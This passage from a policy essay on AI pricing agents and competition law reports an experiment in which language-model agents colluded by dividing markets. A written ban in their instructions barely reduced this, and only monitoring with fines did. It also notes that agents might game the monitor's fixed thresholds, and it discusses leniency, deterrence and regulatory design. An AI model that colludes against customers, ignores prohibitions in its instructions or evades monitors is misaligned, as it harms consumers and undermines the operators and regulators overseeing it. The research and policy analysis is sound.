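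The team started with figures from an earlier study, which show why this is tempting. If the firms together sell Q units of a product, its price is 100 − Q/2. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the product that costs less to make is different for each firm. If they compete, they together sell about 73 units of each product at 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its lower-cost product, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800.

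The team compared three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rules beyond those of the market. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a simple monitoring program checked for signs of market division, such as one firm dominating a product. It issued warnings, then fines that started at 35% of the round's profit and rose to 100%. In serious cases, it suspended a firm. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

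Each regime had 90 runs, spread evenly over six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| Regime | Average grade | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

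Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations. The ban alone had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Knowing about the penalties wasn't enough to make the agents comply consistently. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a standard condition for deterrence, which is that the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least the extra profit from colluding. In the example, the extra profit is about 356 per round. The lowest fine would be 35% of 1,800, or 630, so it deters collusion if the chance of a fine is above about 56%. If an authority caught only one case in 20, the fine would have to be around 7,100, nearly four times the firm's profit for the round.

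The monitor in the experiment could see every firm's output in every round. No authority watches petrol stations or online shops that closely, so real fines would probably deter much less unless they were far larger.

The experiment may also overstate the benefit to customers. The team measured collusion by market concentration and specialisation, which were among the signs that the program penalised. Agents could have learned to avoid those signs without competing much harder. Total profits were 16% lower than with no rules, but fines made up part of that drop. The team acknowledges that agents might game fixed thresholds and that a two-firm market is a narrow test.

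Laws may still work even though the written ban failed. The ban was a sentence in an agent's instructions and carried no penalty, whereas a company that faces a fine can replace its software. But the result suggests that regulators shouldn't accept such a sentence as proof that a company has dealt with the problem.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* looks for AI versions of five tools that people use against cartels: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. Simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024) provide further evidence for sanctions, since learned collusion almost disappeared when programs received a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average.

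Leniency is harder to adapt, because when a program has learned to match prices, there may be nothing to confess. Banerjee (2023) proposes protecting the first seller to cut its price. If rivals retaliate, the scheme makes up the seller's lost revenue. In the kettle market, a shop could then cut its price from £30 to £28 without fearing a price war. In theory, the promise alone restores competition and nobody has to pay. But the mapping paper warns that agents might take turns colluding and claiming rewards, and the scheme would need a funder with enough money to make the promise credible.

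### Better enforcement or a new authority?

Critics of new rules argue that general laws already cover most harmful conduct and that governments should first enforce them properly. This view has good support. Australia's review of consumer law found that broad principles can generally handle AI, and the EU's AI Office was short of staff even without new duties. Hadfield and colleagues, who want new infrastructure for agents, still expect to rely on ordinary liability law.

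Broad new duties could also cost more than the harm they prevent. As an invented example, if 200,000 online shops each spent €2,000 a year on logs and tests, the total would be €400 million, mostly for software that had never harmed anyone. If the duties covered only 1,000 large sellers in markets with few competitors, and each spent €20,000, the total would be €20 million. This difference illustrates why a duty should depend on the market rather than apply to every program that sets a price.

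Duplicate reports are easier to avoid. America's National Response Center takes reports of events such as pollution and railway accidents and forwards each to the right agencies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. If all 30 banks in the earlier example had to report their brief outages, a shared entry point would also make the common cause easier to notice.

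But enforcement can't solve every case. If petrol chains never made an agreement, more investigators wouldn't find one. More cybersecurity staff wouldn't help the patients who can't get appointments.

The case for a single authority rests on these harms. The authority could demand records from every company involved, work out how their systems had reacted to one another, and order a narrow remedy, such as a limit of one reservation per patient for the appointments. Like Britain's competition authority in a market investigation, it wouldn't have to find that anybody had broken the law.

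Such a power could easily become too broad, since almost every large business now has software that reacts to someone else's software. A new authority would compete with existing regulators for the same few engineers. It might also struggle to learn about problems if it could punish the companies that reported them. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems manage to serve both learning and accountability, because fear of punishment discourages reporting.

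America's National Transportation Safety Board is a useful precedent. It investigates accidents across different kinds of transport but has no regulatory authority, and companies cooperate partly to get access to information about the accident. A similar body for AI could have a legal right to see companies' logs and could pass its findings to the relevant regulator. A competition authority could have a reserve power to order changes in markets where no other regulator can act.

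This arrangement seems better than one powerful AI regulator, because it adds an investigator without duplicating the sector authorities. It would be slower, since two bodies would have to handle the hardest cases. Drivers also wouldn't get their money back unless lawmakers added a right to compensation, and that right would be hard to justify against companies that had broken no rule when they set their prices.
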